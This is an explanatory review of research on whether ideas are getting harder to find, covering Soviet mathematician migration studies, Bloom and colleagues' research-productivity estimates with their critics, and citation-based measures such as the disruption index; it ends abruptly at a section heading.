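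Cheap computers could also have encouraged collaboration more in the Soviet-rich subfields than in the Soviet-poor ones, even without the Soviet collapse. The three Soviet-rich subfields belong to analysis, the branch of mathematics that developed from calculus, and have many uses in engineering and computing. The Soviet-poor subfields belong to algebra and geometry. A test of whether team size rises steadily with Soviet strength across all 33 subfields gave a positive estimate, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Comparing the top three, five or ten subfields with all the others gave clearer results, with extra increases of about 4% to 5%.

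### Soviet migrants or Soviet ideas?

More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse, and their arrival could have changed team sizes even if no one learned anything from them. For instance, a mathematician facing more competition for jobs may take on more joint projects to reduce the risk of having nothing to publish. Leaving out papers with Soviet authors doesn't rule out this explanation, because the competition affected everyone else.

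Citations offer some evidence that ideas mattered. In a sample of 1,012 papers from leading journals, references to Soviet journals rose by 0.4 per paper more in Soviet-rich subfields than in Soviet-poor ones. This was a big change, since the average paper had only 0.3 such references. It was concentrated among papers with more authors. But competition might also have led mathematicians to read more Soviet work and form larger teams, so citations alone can't establish whether ideas mattered.

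Japan provides a better test because it had a large mathematical community but received almost no Soviet migrants. Borjas and Doran count seven, against 4,848 mathematicians already there. In Japanese journals, Agrawal and colleagues found an extra increase in team size of about 7% in the Soviet-rich subfields, nearly the same as worldwide. Foreigners also publish in Japanese journals, so they looked separately at journals without an international ranking and found an effect at least as large. In the published version, they also report that the effect appears in countries outside the United States and is not correlated with the number of Soviet scholars living in each.

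Competition for journal space could still have affected Japan, since the Soviets no longer needed special permission to publish abroad. But Borjas and Doran found no statistically significant loss of output among Japanese mathematicians who worked on Soviet specialties, which makes competition less likely to explain the result. Japanese teams thus seem to have grown without the loss of output that competition caused in America. Agrawal and colleagues still say they cannot definitively reject a role for the job market.

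### American mathematicians in Soviet specialties

Borjas and Doran followed 29,392 American mathematicians to find out whether the new ideas started a golden age for Americans working on the same subjects. They calculated how closely the mix of fields each person had published in before 1990 matched the Soviet mix. On one measure, a score of 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect match. They then compared each person's output before and after 1992, when large numbers of Soviet mathematicians began to arrive.

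The mathematicians with the most overlap published less. Moving from a score of 0 to 1 reduced output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over 17 years, a period in which the average American published 6.8. The often repeated claim that output fell by a third is based on this comparison. But hardly anyone had a score near 1. The highest score among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63, and the average doctoral adviser scored 0.09.

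A more realistic figure comes from the quarter of American mathematicians with the greatest overlap. They published 4,015 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, 21% fewer than expected from their earlier records. The quarter with the least overlap published 39% more than expected, so 21% is only a rough estimate. But the decline persisted when Borjas and Doran allowed for each field changing differently over time, so it doesn't just reflect Soviet specialties going out of fashion.

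Mathematicians with high overlap also produced nearly a fifth fewer papers that ranked among the most cited 10% of their year. Those who wrote papers with a Soviet émigré did not see this decline, but they did no better than before. They may also have been unusually good mathematicians to begin with.

Young mathematicians suffered most of the harm. Full overlap raised the chance that a mathematician would stop publishing in any given year by about 50%, and the effect was much stronger for those with less than ten years' experience. Mathematicians with more overlap were also more likely to change institution. Mathematicians who left a department that hired an émigré typically went to one that published far less. However, elite departments did much of the hiring, and people who leave them tend to go to departments that publish less anyway.

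### Limited posts and limited attention

Borjas and Doran blame these losses on two shortages, the first of which was a shortage of posts. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in the 82 leading American mathematics departments fell from 3,740 to 3,613, just as several hundred highly productive competitors arrived. Unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all of them refused. A mathematician who lost a research post might have to teach more or take a job on Wall Street, which left less time to prove theorems.

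The second shortage is of attention. Scientists can absorb only so much new work, so when more good papers appear, some that would have found readers go unread and uncited. The same reading limit applies here to a researcher's audience, so a mathematician may understand everything she needs to and still fail because nobody has time to read her work.

Borjas and Doran compared countries to separate the effects of the two shortages. Losses tended to be larger where more Soviet mathematicians had settled, which suggests a shortage of posts. They also tended to be larger where mathematicians published in journals shared with the rest of the world, which suggests a shortage of attention or of space in those journals. These two factors account for about 80% of the variation in losses among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, but ten countries are very few for such a comparison. Across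 26 countries, the figure falls to between 17% and 37%.

Some of the decline may simply have come from Americans discovering that problems they had spent years on had already been solved in the Soviet Union. They would then publish less, even though mathematics as a whole had lost no results. This resembles fishing out, since the Soviets had taken some of the easier results first. It also complicates the evidence on teams, because mathematicians might have needed more help if the remaining problems were harder, even with no more to learn. Newcomers' greater specialization favors the burden of knowledge over fishing out, but the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

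### More knowledge and the rate of discovery

Together, the two studies make a good case that a larger stock of knowledge changes how people organize research. Mathematicians worked in larger teams and on fewer topics in the fields that gained the most new knowledge, and the result from Japan makes it hard to attribute this entirely to migration. However, the studies are not independent, since both rely on the same event and nearly the same ranking of fields.

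The evidence does not show that discovery slowed. Borjas and Doran estimate that Americans and émigrés in the United States together published 9,245 papers a year from 1992 to 1999, compared with 9,482 predicted from American records alone. A second method, covering the years to 2008, puts the total slightly above the prediction. Neither difference is statistically significant. If a lack of ideas had been holding American mathematics back, we might expect the influx of Soviet ideas to have increased output sharply. With a fixed number of posts and limited space in journals, better ideas could instead have replaced worse ones without changing the number of papers. Citations per paper would then have risen, but over the years to 2008 papers and citations were both about 4% above the prediction.

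It is also unclear how far the results apply outside mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the 33% increase in team size in the Soviet-rich subfields to the new knowledge. Mathematicians need little equipment and have unusually small teams, so the share could well be lower in physics, where expensive machines give people another reason to collaborate. The shock was also sudden. Trained researchers had to deal with decades of results at once, and they might have needed less help if the same results had arrived gradually. Jones's theory is about gradual growth, so the Soviet case may overstate the effect he had in mind.

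Larger teams would slow discovery if each member spent as much time on each paper as before and the papers were no better. If each paper then needed 8% more authors, the number of papers per person would fall by about 7%. But co-authors may each spend less time on a paper, or write a better one together, and author counts do not measure time or quality.

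## Computer chips, crops and medicines: output per researcher

To find out whether research has become less productive, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared how much firms and governments spent on improving several technologies with how fast those technologies improved. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden of knowledge.) In almost every case, effort grew many times over while the rate of improvement stayed about the same or fell. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 reached the same conclusion.

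### Growth as productivity times researchers

The study starts from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If a technology improves by 2% a year and 100 researchers work on it, each contributes 0.02 percentage points. If it still improves by 2% a year when 200 people work on it, research productivity has halved. This is true by definition, but many models of economic growth also assume that research productivity stays constant, so that a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a steady percentage forever. Bloom and colleagues test that assumption.

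This measure divides a percentage improvement by the number of researchers, so it treats an idea as a proportional improvement. An idea that raises a crop's yield by 1% counts the same whether it adds one bushel to 100 or two to 200. Bloom and colleagues chose this unit because growth models use it, and they note that patent statistics for most of the 20th century are consistent with it.

They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research and development spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. A laboratory that spends $10 million when graduates earn $50,000 counts as 200 researchers, even if it employs 80 people and spends the rest on equipment. They divide by wages because wages rise as an economy grows, so spending alone would show effort growing even if the same number of people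 did the research.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth in chips

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014, which makes the calculation short:

- Growth: ln 2 ÷ 2 years = 0.35, or 35% a year throughout
- Effort: 1 in 1971 and 18 in 2014
- Research productivity: 35 ÷ 1 = 35 in 1971, and 35 ÷ 18 = 1.9 in 2014
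- Average fall: ln 18 ÷ 43 years = 0.067, or 6.7% a year

These rates are compounded continuously, so a doubling every two years is growth of 35% a year. With annual compounding, it would be 41%. Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, because the exact rise in effort was slightly more than 18-fold. At that rate, research productivity halves about every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have been doubling every 41 days by 2014.

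Deciding whose spending to count is difficult. The data cover 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers around the world, but companies such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips. Bloom and colleagues therefore used each company's patents to estimate how much of its research concerned semiconductors. Depending on how they did this, productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and 26. Counting Intel alone gives a factor of 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. The main result could also overstate the decline if the early data leave out firms that later disappeared, because research effort would then seem to have grown more than it did. To reduce this risk, Bloom and colleagues included firms that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild.

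### Crops, medicines, firms and the whole economy

They repeated the calculation wherever they could find data on both improvement and effort. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn, research on seeds only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9% |
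| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | 6.2% |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | None: rose 1.7-fold | None: rose 1.3% |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 3.5% |
| All cancers, per publication | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.6% |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 10.1% |
| Firms' sales, three decades of data | From 1980 | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 11.1% |
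| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 5.1% |

The crop figures depend heavily on which research is included. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For corn, spending on better seeds rose 23-fold while the growth rate of yields fell by more than half, so research productivity fell 52-fold. If research on herbicides and pesticides is included, the fall is 12-fold. For cotton, including that research changes the result from a fall in research productivity to a rise.

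In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. They also estimated how many years of life people gained from falling death rates for particular diseases. Since they couldn't find research spending for each disease, they measured effort by the number of publications or clinical trials. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

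The number of publications is a doubtful measure of research effort, because splitting the same work into more papers raises the count. A published trial represents a more definite amount of work, but trials also vary widely in size. For cancer as a whole, productivity fell nearly fivefold per trial but hardly at all per publication.

The evidence from firms covers more of the economy but is less precise. It uses growth in sales, stock market value or employment as a sign of new ideas, but these can change for other reasons. For example, a young company's sales often grow quickly when it goes public and more slowly later, whatever the quality of its research. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, although including them made little difference.

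For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured improvement by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. That growth slowed by a factor of less than two between the 1930s and the 2000s, so most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort.

This result matters because each technology could become harder to improve without research becoming less productive overall. Steam power gave way to electricity, and semiconductors and gene editing came later. If new fields like these had made up for exhausted ones, research productivity across the economy would have held steady. Bloom and colleagues allow that finding new kinds of products might be as easy as ever if all the additional research had gone into improving existing ones, but they consider this unlikely.

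Chips had one of the fastest declines in research productivity in the table, but they are one of the best cases when judged by how much harder each improvement makes the next. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, a ratio of 0.2. In the economy as a whole, it fell by about 5% a year while total factor productivity grew by only 1.5%, a ratio of more than 3. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore made the next require about 15% more research, while a doubling of total factor productivity would make the next require roughly ten times as much. Research productivity fell so quickly in chips because companies kept spending more on research, as better chips were worth a great deal to them.

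### Percentages or absolute gains

A critic could say that the decline results from how an idea is defined. An engineer who adds the same number of transistors every year contributes a shrinking percentage, even if improvements get no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues accept that their definition is a convenience, and say that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

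Whether chip research became more or less productive depends on the unit of output. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold. Output per unit of effort fell 18-fold if counted in doublings, but rose roughly 160,000-fold if counted in transistors added. Neither figure measures how much chip designers' inventiveness changed.

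In the other cases, the decline depends much less on measuring gains as percentages. Corn yields roughly doubled, so measuring the gains in bushels would reduce the fall from 52-fold to about 26-fold. At 1.5% a year, total factor productivity would have nearly tripled from the 1930s to the 2000s, so measuring its gains in absolute terms would still leave a fall of about 14-fold. For medicines, Bloom and colleagues counted drugs and years of life instead of using percentages, and in most cases still found a large decline.

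They use percentages elsewhere because living standards depend on percentage growth. An extra $1,000 of income makes less difference to a rich country than to a poor one. That suits an economist who wants to know whether growth can continue. Percentages are less useful for deciding whether discoveries have become harder for people to make, because a steady percentage increase requires a larger absolute improvement every year.

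### Decades between research and results

Breeding a new variety of wheat takes years, farmers take more years to adopt it, and pests may eventually overcome its resistance. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that the calculation leaves out these delays and losses, because it treats research as raising productivity almost as soon as it is funded, and then forever. Agricultural economists more often assume that the benefits build up and then fade over 35 to 50 years.

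The alternative that Alston and Pardey describe has two steps. Past research adds up to a stock of useful knowledge, K, and productivity depends on that stock:

K = w₀ × R₀ + w₁ × R₁ + w₂ × R₂ + …

productivity = c × K^b

R₀ is this year's research, R₁ is last year's, and so on. The weights w start near zero, rise as people adopt the results, and fall as the results go out of date. The constants c and b relate the stock to productivity. If b is 0.3 and research grows by 4% a year, then in the long run the stock also grows by 4% a year and productivity grows by 1.2%. Productivity growth divided by research effort therefore falls by 4% a year, even though each dollar of research adds as much to the stock as before.

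If research spending stayed constant in this model, productivity would eventually stop growing, because new varieties would only make up for losses to pests and a changing climate. So on either view, steady growth requires more and more research, but the two sides disagree about whether that makes research less productive. Alston and Pardey say there is "no doubt" that growth per unit of effort has gone down, and their version of the US calculation shows a 38-fold fall between 1935 and 2005, but they deny that this ratio measures how hard it is to find ideas.

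The delay between research and growth would by itself change little. If research effort grows at a steady rate, comparing today's growth with the effort of 20 years ago shows a similar decline in output per researcher. It matters more that knowledge goes out of date, because some research then has to prevent losses, and growth figures don't include prevented losses.

Alston and Pardey measure output more directly for wheat breeding. They report that American farmers adopted about four new varieties a year in the 1920s, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The average age of the varieties in use, weighted by area, fell from 36 years in 1919 to 9 in 2019. The number of wheat-breeding scientists has stayed near 200 since 1970. The stock of past research grew nearly fivefold between 1970 and 2017, but the number of new varieties relative to that stock has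 not declined over the past 20 to 30 years.

This is good evidence that breeders haven't run out of varieties to produce, but the amount of progress each variety represents can change. Farmers may replace varieties more often because pests overcome them faster, or because companies market more of them. Yields grew by about 1% a year on average over the century, and that rate has been falling. Each new variety must therefore be adding less to yields than before, although some of its value may be in keeping yields from falling.

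Alston and Pardey also cite a review of 3,426 estimates of the financial return to agricultural research, which found returns as high as ever. But returns can stay high even if each 1% improvement takes more research, because a 1% improvement is worth more when the harvest is larger.

### Total factor productivity as a measure of ideas

The 41-fold fall, the study's most striking result, relies on total factor productivity as an indirect measure of ideas. Total factor productivity also rises when workers and money move from badly run firms to better ones, even if no one invents anything. Bloom and colleagues raise this problem, and add that their measure of effort leaves out foreign research that benefits Americans. That measure also includes some spending that has little to do with research, because the national accounts put films, music and books in the same category as research and development.

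They reply that no reasonable correction would reverse the trend. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true growth in the 2000s would have to have been 41 times the measured rate, or 41% a year if statisticians recorded 1%. Counting foreign research would probably make the decline steeper, because other countries have also expanded their laboratories. Alston and Pardey excluded films and books by counting only research and development spending, and also adjusted for prices differently. They found that effort still rose about 17-fold between 1935 and 2015.

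The size of the fall depends on the starting decade. Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. Growth in the 1930s may have come partly from firms reorganizing during the Depression. The 41-fold figure is therefore best treated as a sign of the direction and rough scale of the change. The chip, crop and drug figures don't rely on total factor productivity.

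### A larger and less selective workforce

A profession that grows quickly may have to accept less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the number of American researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the labor force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. They conclude that researchers' average ability fell by 49%. If so, the total supply of research ability grew only about threefold, and this drop in average ability explains a large part of the apparent fall in research productivity.

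Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. In surveys of college graduates, people who left research had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to leaving are less able than average. The spread of researchers' earnings also widened as the workforce grew, as we would expect if it had taken in people of more varied ability. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the decline in researchers' average ability to the expansion of college education. But the share of graduates who go into research has fallen, which slightly raised the average.

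Bloom and colleagues thought their measure of research effort already accounted for differences in talent, because a less able researcher earns less and so adds less to research spending. But they divide that spending by an average wage, which also falls when less able people join. Suppose a laboratory employs one researcher for $100,000 and hires a second, half as able, for $50,000. Spending and total ability both rise by half, but the average wage falls to $75,000. Dividing $150,000 by $75,000 gives two researchers, so measured effort doubles.

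Bloom and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the spread of college education could cause this kind of problem. They repeated their calculations using national income per person instead of graduates' wages and got similar results. Research productivity across the economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. Even if Ekerdt and Wu's estimate is fully correct, it explains a factor of about two, so a roughly fourfold fall would remain unexplained.

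The estimate is uncertain. Ekerdt and Wu put the fall in ability at 60% in a draft from May 2024 and at 49% six months later. The estimate also assumes that employers pay people according to how good they are at research, but someone may earn less because she works in an unfashionable subject or plans to leave.

In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence that doesn't depend on wages. They compared two generations of Americans who took the same military aptitude test as part of a long-running survey. Scientists and engineers in the later generation had lower and more varied scores, while scores in other occupations showed no such change. They also found that inventors who obtained their first patents in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations for their early work than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for differences between years. They acknowledge that newer inventors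 may take longer to become productive, as the burden of knowledge predicts.

If Ekerdt and Wu are right, part of the decline is temporary. Researchers' average ability should stop falling once their share of the workforce stops growing, and Ekerdt and Wu calculate that this would nearly double the long-run growth rate that standard models predict. Their explanation involves mental ability but not a limit on what people can read or understand, because the most able researchers may achieve as much as ever while new colleagues bring down the average.

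Output per researcher could also fall as the workforce grows because more people pursue the same ideas. To test this, Bloom and colleagues assumed that research output rises with effort to the power of three quarters, so that doubling effort raises output by about 68%. The 18-fold rise in chip research then counts as about a 9-fold rise, and the decline in productivity is smaller but still large. Such duplication is a failure of coordination, and it could happen even if every researcher had read everything.

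### More patents and less growth

An article in the magazine Asterisk argues that the measured fall in research productivity reflects a problem in markets. It uses an example similar to this one, in which breeders develop better seeds every year but farmers don't buy them. Yields would stagnate, and the calculation would show research productivity falling, although the breeders were doing as well as ever. The article draws on a 2025 study by Teresa Fort and her co-authors, which measured ideas by counting patents.

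According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977. The ratio varies so much that the researchers can't be sure it increased, but it clearly hasn't fallen by close to the amounts in the table. Firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents for each dollar of research. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The telephone, the typewriter and frozen food all meet this test.

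The obvious weakness is that firms may have become more willing to patent. Earlier studies, which the economist Zvi Griliches reviewed in 1994, found that patents per dollar of research were declining. If the ratio can fall for decades and then rise, it may depend on patent law and business strategy as much as on the supply of ideas. Breakthrough patents are a better measure, since a company can't easily control how later inventors word their patents. But new vocabulary can spread because a field is fashionable, and software companies now file many patents in similar language. Investors also seem to value the average new patent less than they used to. Asterisk takes this as a sign that good inventions earn less, but it could also mean that the inventions are less valuable.

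Asterisk's own explanation is that better firms no longer take business from worse ones as they once did. It cites research that found the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, while less productive firms have gained market share. Possible causes include market power, regulation and poor investment decisions, but according to the article, nobody knows which matters most.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a later version of the original study, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They confirm that patents per unit of research have increased, but they find that the relationship between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has been fairly steady. If firms had become worse at turning inventions into growth, we might expect that relationship to have weakened. The decline is in the part of growth that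 patents don't explain, so something other than invention may have supported growth in earlier decades and then faded.

Fort and colleagues and Bloom and colleagues can both be right about their own measures, since a dollar of research could produce as many patents as before while total growth per dollar fell. The difference matters for whether machines can speed up discovery. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank EIG, points out that a large supply of artificial researchers is the obvious remedy if the main constraint is low output per researcher. If the constraint lies elsewhere, many of the artificial researchers' ideas could go unused.

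### How much of the decline could come from the mind?

Most of these critics agree that each percentage point of growth now takes more research spending than it used to. That ratio can't show the cause, and it isn't a direct measure of human thought. In wheat breeding, for instance, Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort at least doubled between 1969 and 2009, while Alston and Pardey's count of scientists barely changed after 1970. Across the whole economy, the number of researchers matches the spending figures more closely, since the number of American researchers grew about sixfold after 1960.

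The burden of knowledge probably explains only part of the decline. Research productivity falls by 5.1% a year, or 40% in a decade. Inventors' later start shortens their careers by less than 2% per decade, and the growth of patent teams between 1975 and 1999 would reduce patents per person by about 12% a decade if the additional inventors contributed nothing. These periods and measures don't match exactly, but together the two effects explain at most about a third of the decline. Narrower researchers may also have fewer or worse ideas, but neither figure includes this loss, and nobody has measured it well.

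Some of the case studies fit poorly with the idea that researchers are increasingly limited by how much they can read as the literature grows. Research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. New drugs per unit of effort had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold fall by 2014. The medical literature kept growing during both periods of improvement, so something else must have outweighed any effect of having more to read. New methods may have done so, which would fit fishing out. Changes in regulation or in which diseases companies chose to work on could also explain the recovery in drugs.

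Over longer periods, growth has sped up even as output per unit of effort has declined. The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts that ideas become harder to find, but argues that people also get better at finding them and put more resources into the search. On this view, the balance between these forces explains only part of the slowdown of the last 50 years, and growth has usually accelerated over history. Even if each person's cognitive capacity were fixed, growth could still accelerate as long as each generation had more researchers and better tools.

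## Large fields and the disruption index: whether new papers displace old ones

A larger research workforce publishes more papers, but each scientist still has time to read only a few of them. Borjas and Doran suspected that such a shortage of attention harmed American mathematicians after 1990. If the same shortage affects all of science, new ideas should have the most trouble getting noticed in the fields that publish the most.

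*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examines whether new papers displace old ones. It uses data from the Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, covering 90.6 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations. Chu and Evans treat each of the 241 Web of Science subjects, such as oncology or applied physics, as a field, and measure its size by the number of papers it publishes in a year. They then look at which papers in the same field that year's authors cited.

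### Citations in small and large fields

As a field grows, its citations concentrate on a small group of papers, as in electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in the data.

| Papers published in the year | Share of citations to the most-cited 0.1% | To the most-cited 1% | To the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
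| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also change less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers every year and compared the ranking with the next year's, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In fields with 100,000 papers a year, papers in the top 1% receive as many citations each year as they did the year before. Papers just below them receive about 17% fewer each year, and papers outside the top 5% receive about a quarter fewer.

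New papers rarely join the most-cited group in a large field, and those that do get there faster than in a small field. Among papers published in 1980, those that reached the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years in a field of 1,000 and less than a year in a field of 100,000. The slower rise would fit researchers gradually finding a paper through the references in other papers. Chu and Evans conclude that a paper in a large field that doesn't become famous almost at once probably never will.

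### Why overloaded readers might cite the same papers

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. In the first, readers and reviewers have too many new papers to consider each on its merits, so they save time by asking which well-known work a paper resembles. A paper that doesn't resemble well-known work is harder to publish and less likely to find readers, so authors learn to present their work as a continuation of something famous and avoid ideas they can't present this way. As a result, new papers keep citing the same few old ones.

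The second mechanism is competition between new ideas. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains drop slowly, one grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they drop quickly, many small avalanches run into each other and none gets far. Likewise, an idea that spreads from reader to reader needs time to get through a field before the next idea arrives.

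In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans follow individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%, and about two points less likely to go to one in the bottom half. The size of the field when the author first published made far less difference. This distinguishes their theory from the burden of knowledge, which affects people mainly while they train. Experienced engineers changed their citation habits too, as we would expect if they had run out of time to read.

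*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* offers some indirect support. It finds that new biomedical discoveries tend to combine facts already close together in the literature, and suggests that scientists may be using a mental shortcut, though neither study observed scientists reading.

### Other reasons for a stable canon

Chu and Evans accept that they can't rule out other causes, most obviously age. Researchers in a young field may try many directions before they settle on a productive one and the field grows. Field size and age are hard to separate, though in some fields, such as biochemistry, they didn't rise closely together. After allowing for the passage of time, Chu and Evans estimate that a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. A hundredfold increase would then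 raise it by 0.18, while the raw difference between small and large fields is 0.49. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.18 comes from comparing each field with itself, but size alone may well explain less than half of the pattern.

Chance also makes small fields look more changeable. A paper that would normally get 20 citations a year will often vary by four or five, which is enough to reorder a list of 50 papers. A paper that would normally get 2,000 varies by about 45, or 2%, so its rank would hardly change even if readers in both fields chose what to cite in the same way. But chance can't explain why the top 1% of papers get a larger share of citations in large fields, because it would inflate their share most in small fields.

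A field can progress even when its most-cited papers stay the same. The same article has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982. It describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, and biologists cite it because they use the method. Chu and Evans agree that molecular biology was hardly stagnant over that period. New ideas may also be replacing old ones within specialties too small to see when papers are grouped into the 241 subjects.

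Institutions could produce the same concentration even if researchers were not overloaded. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* reports that biologists keep studying the same human genes and neglect promising ones that they already have the technology to study. Its possible explanations include the supply of laboratory reagents, the preferences of funders and the career prospects of junior researchers. A young biologist might know that a neglected gene is promising and still avoid it because working on it could hurt her career.

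### The disruption index

Citation counts show which papers people use, but not whether a new paper has replaced an old one. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, measured replacement with the disruption index, also called the CD index. It sorts later papers into three groups:

- a: those that cite the paper in question but none of its references
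- b: those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references
- c: those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper

The score is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If 10 later papers cite a paper but not its references, 5 cite both, and 5 cite only the references, the paper's score is (10 − 5) / 20 = 0.25. A score of 1 means that all the later papers cite only the paper, and a score of −1 means that they all cite both. Park and colleagues count citations from the first five years after publication.

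Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 on the disruption index, because later researchers had little reason to cite Linus Pauling's proposed triple helix. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which gave physicists a way to calculate electronic structure, scores −0.22 because people went on citing the earlier theorems it relied on. A low score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant. Both papers reported work that won a Nobel Prize, as did a 1970 paper by David Baltimore that scores −0.55.

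The study covers about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. Average disruption scores fell in every broad area. They dropped from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Most of the decline came early. It also appears in papers from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* and among Nobel-winning papers, so an increase in poor papers can't be the whole explanation.

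Meanwhile, the number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed. The average disruption score fell because the literature grew and most of the additional papers had low scores. This resembles the fall in research productivity, since more effort produced about the same number of breakthroughs. But if the additional papers were useful routine work, publishing them was no loss to science.

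Park and colleagues also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on citations. The number of different words in papers' titles fell relative to the total number of words. This is weak evidence, because words repeat more as a body of text grows, and the number of titles grew each year. A more interesting change is that "produce", "determine" and "measure" were among the most common verbs in titles in the 1950s, while "improve", "enhance" and "increase" had become common by the 2000s.

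### Narrower use of earlier work

Park and colleagues attribute part of the decline to researchers using a narrower range of earlier knowledge. Over time, papers in the same field cited a less varied set of works, and a larger share of citations went to the most cited 1% of papers. Authors also cited themselves more often, and the average age of the works they cited rose. Papers with these citation patterns tended to have lower disruption scores. Park and colleagues suggest that scientists may be struggling to keep up with new knowledge and relying on older work they already know, which is close to Chu and Evans's first mechanism.

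The two studies reached different results about the effect of growth itself. Chu and Evans also used the disruption index, and estimated that 49% of papers have a positive score in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and 13% in a field with 100,000. Park and colleagues found that as the stock of knowledge in a field grew, patents became less disruptive but papers became slightly more disruptive. They reconcile this with their explanation by distinguishing the knowledge that exists from the knowledge that people use. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that a larger literature doesn't reduce disruption by itself.

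They also argue that fishing out would have affected fields at different times, as each ran out of easy discoveries. The decline is similar across fields, so they look for a cause common to all of science. However, a fault in the measurement would also affect every field at once.

### Papers with no recorded references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) believe they found such a fault in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so b and c are both zero. The formula becomes a / a, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once anyone cites it.

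Park and colleagues' charts of the score distribution did not show these papers, because a bug in their plotting software dropped the highest values. When Holst and colleagues redrew the charts, another 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents appeared with a score of exactly 1. Park and colleagues had included them in the averages.

These papers make up only 4.3% of the total but can have a large effect on the average, because most other scores are close to zero. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of the papers from an early year have no recorded references and the rest average 0.02. The overall average is then 0.31. If only 2% of the papers from a later year have no recorded references, the overall average falls to 0.04, even though the rest still average 0.02.

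When Holst and colleagues removed every paper and patent with a disruption score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. This test also removes any paper that deserved a score of 1, but most apparently didn't. In SciSciNet, a database they used to check the result, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They then checked the original documents for 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. They attribute the decline to databases getting better at recording references.

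### Longer reference lists

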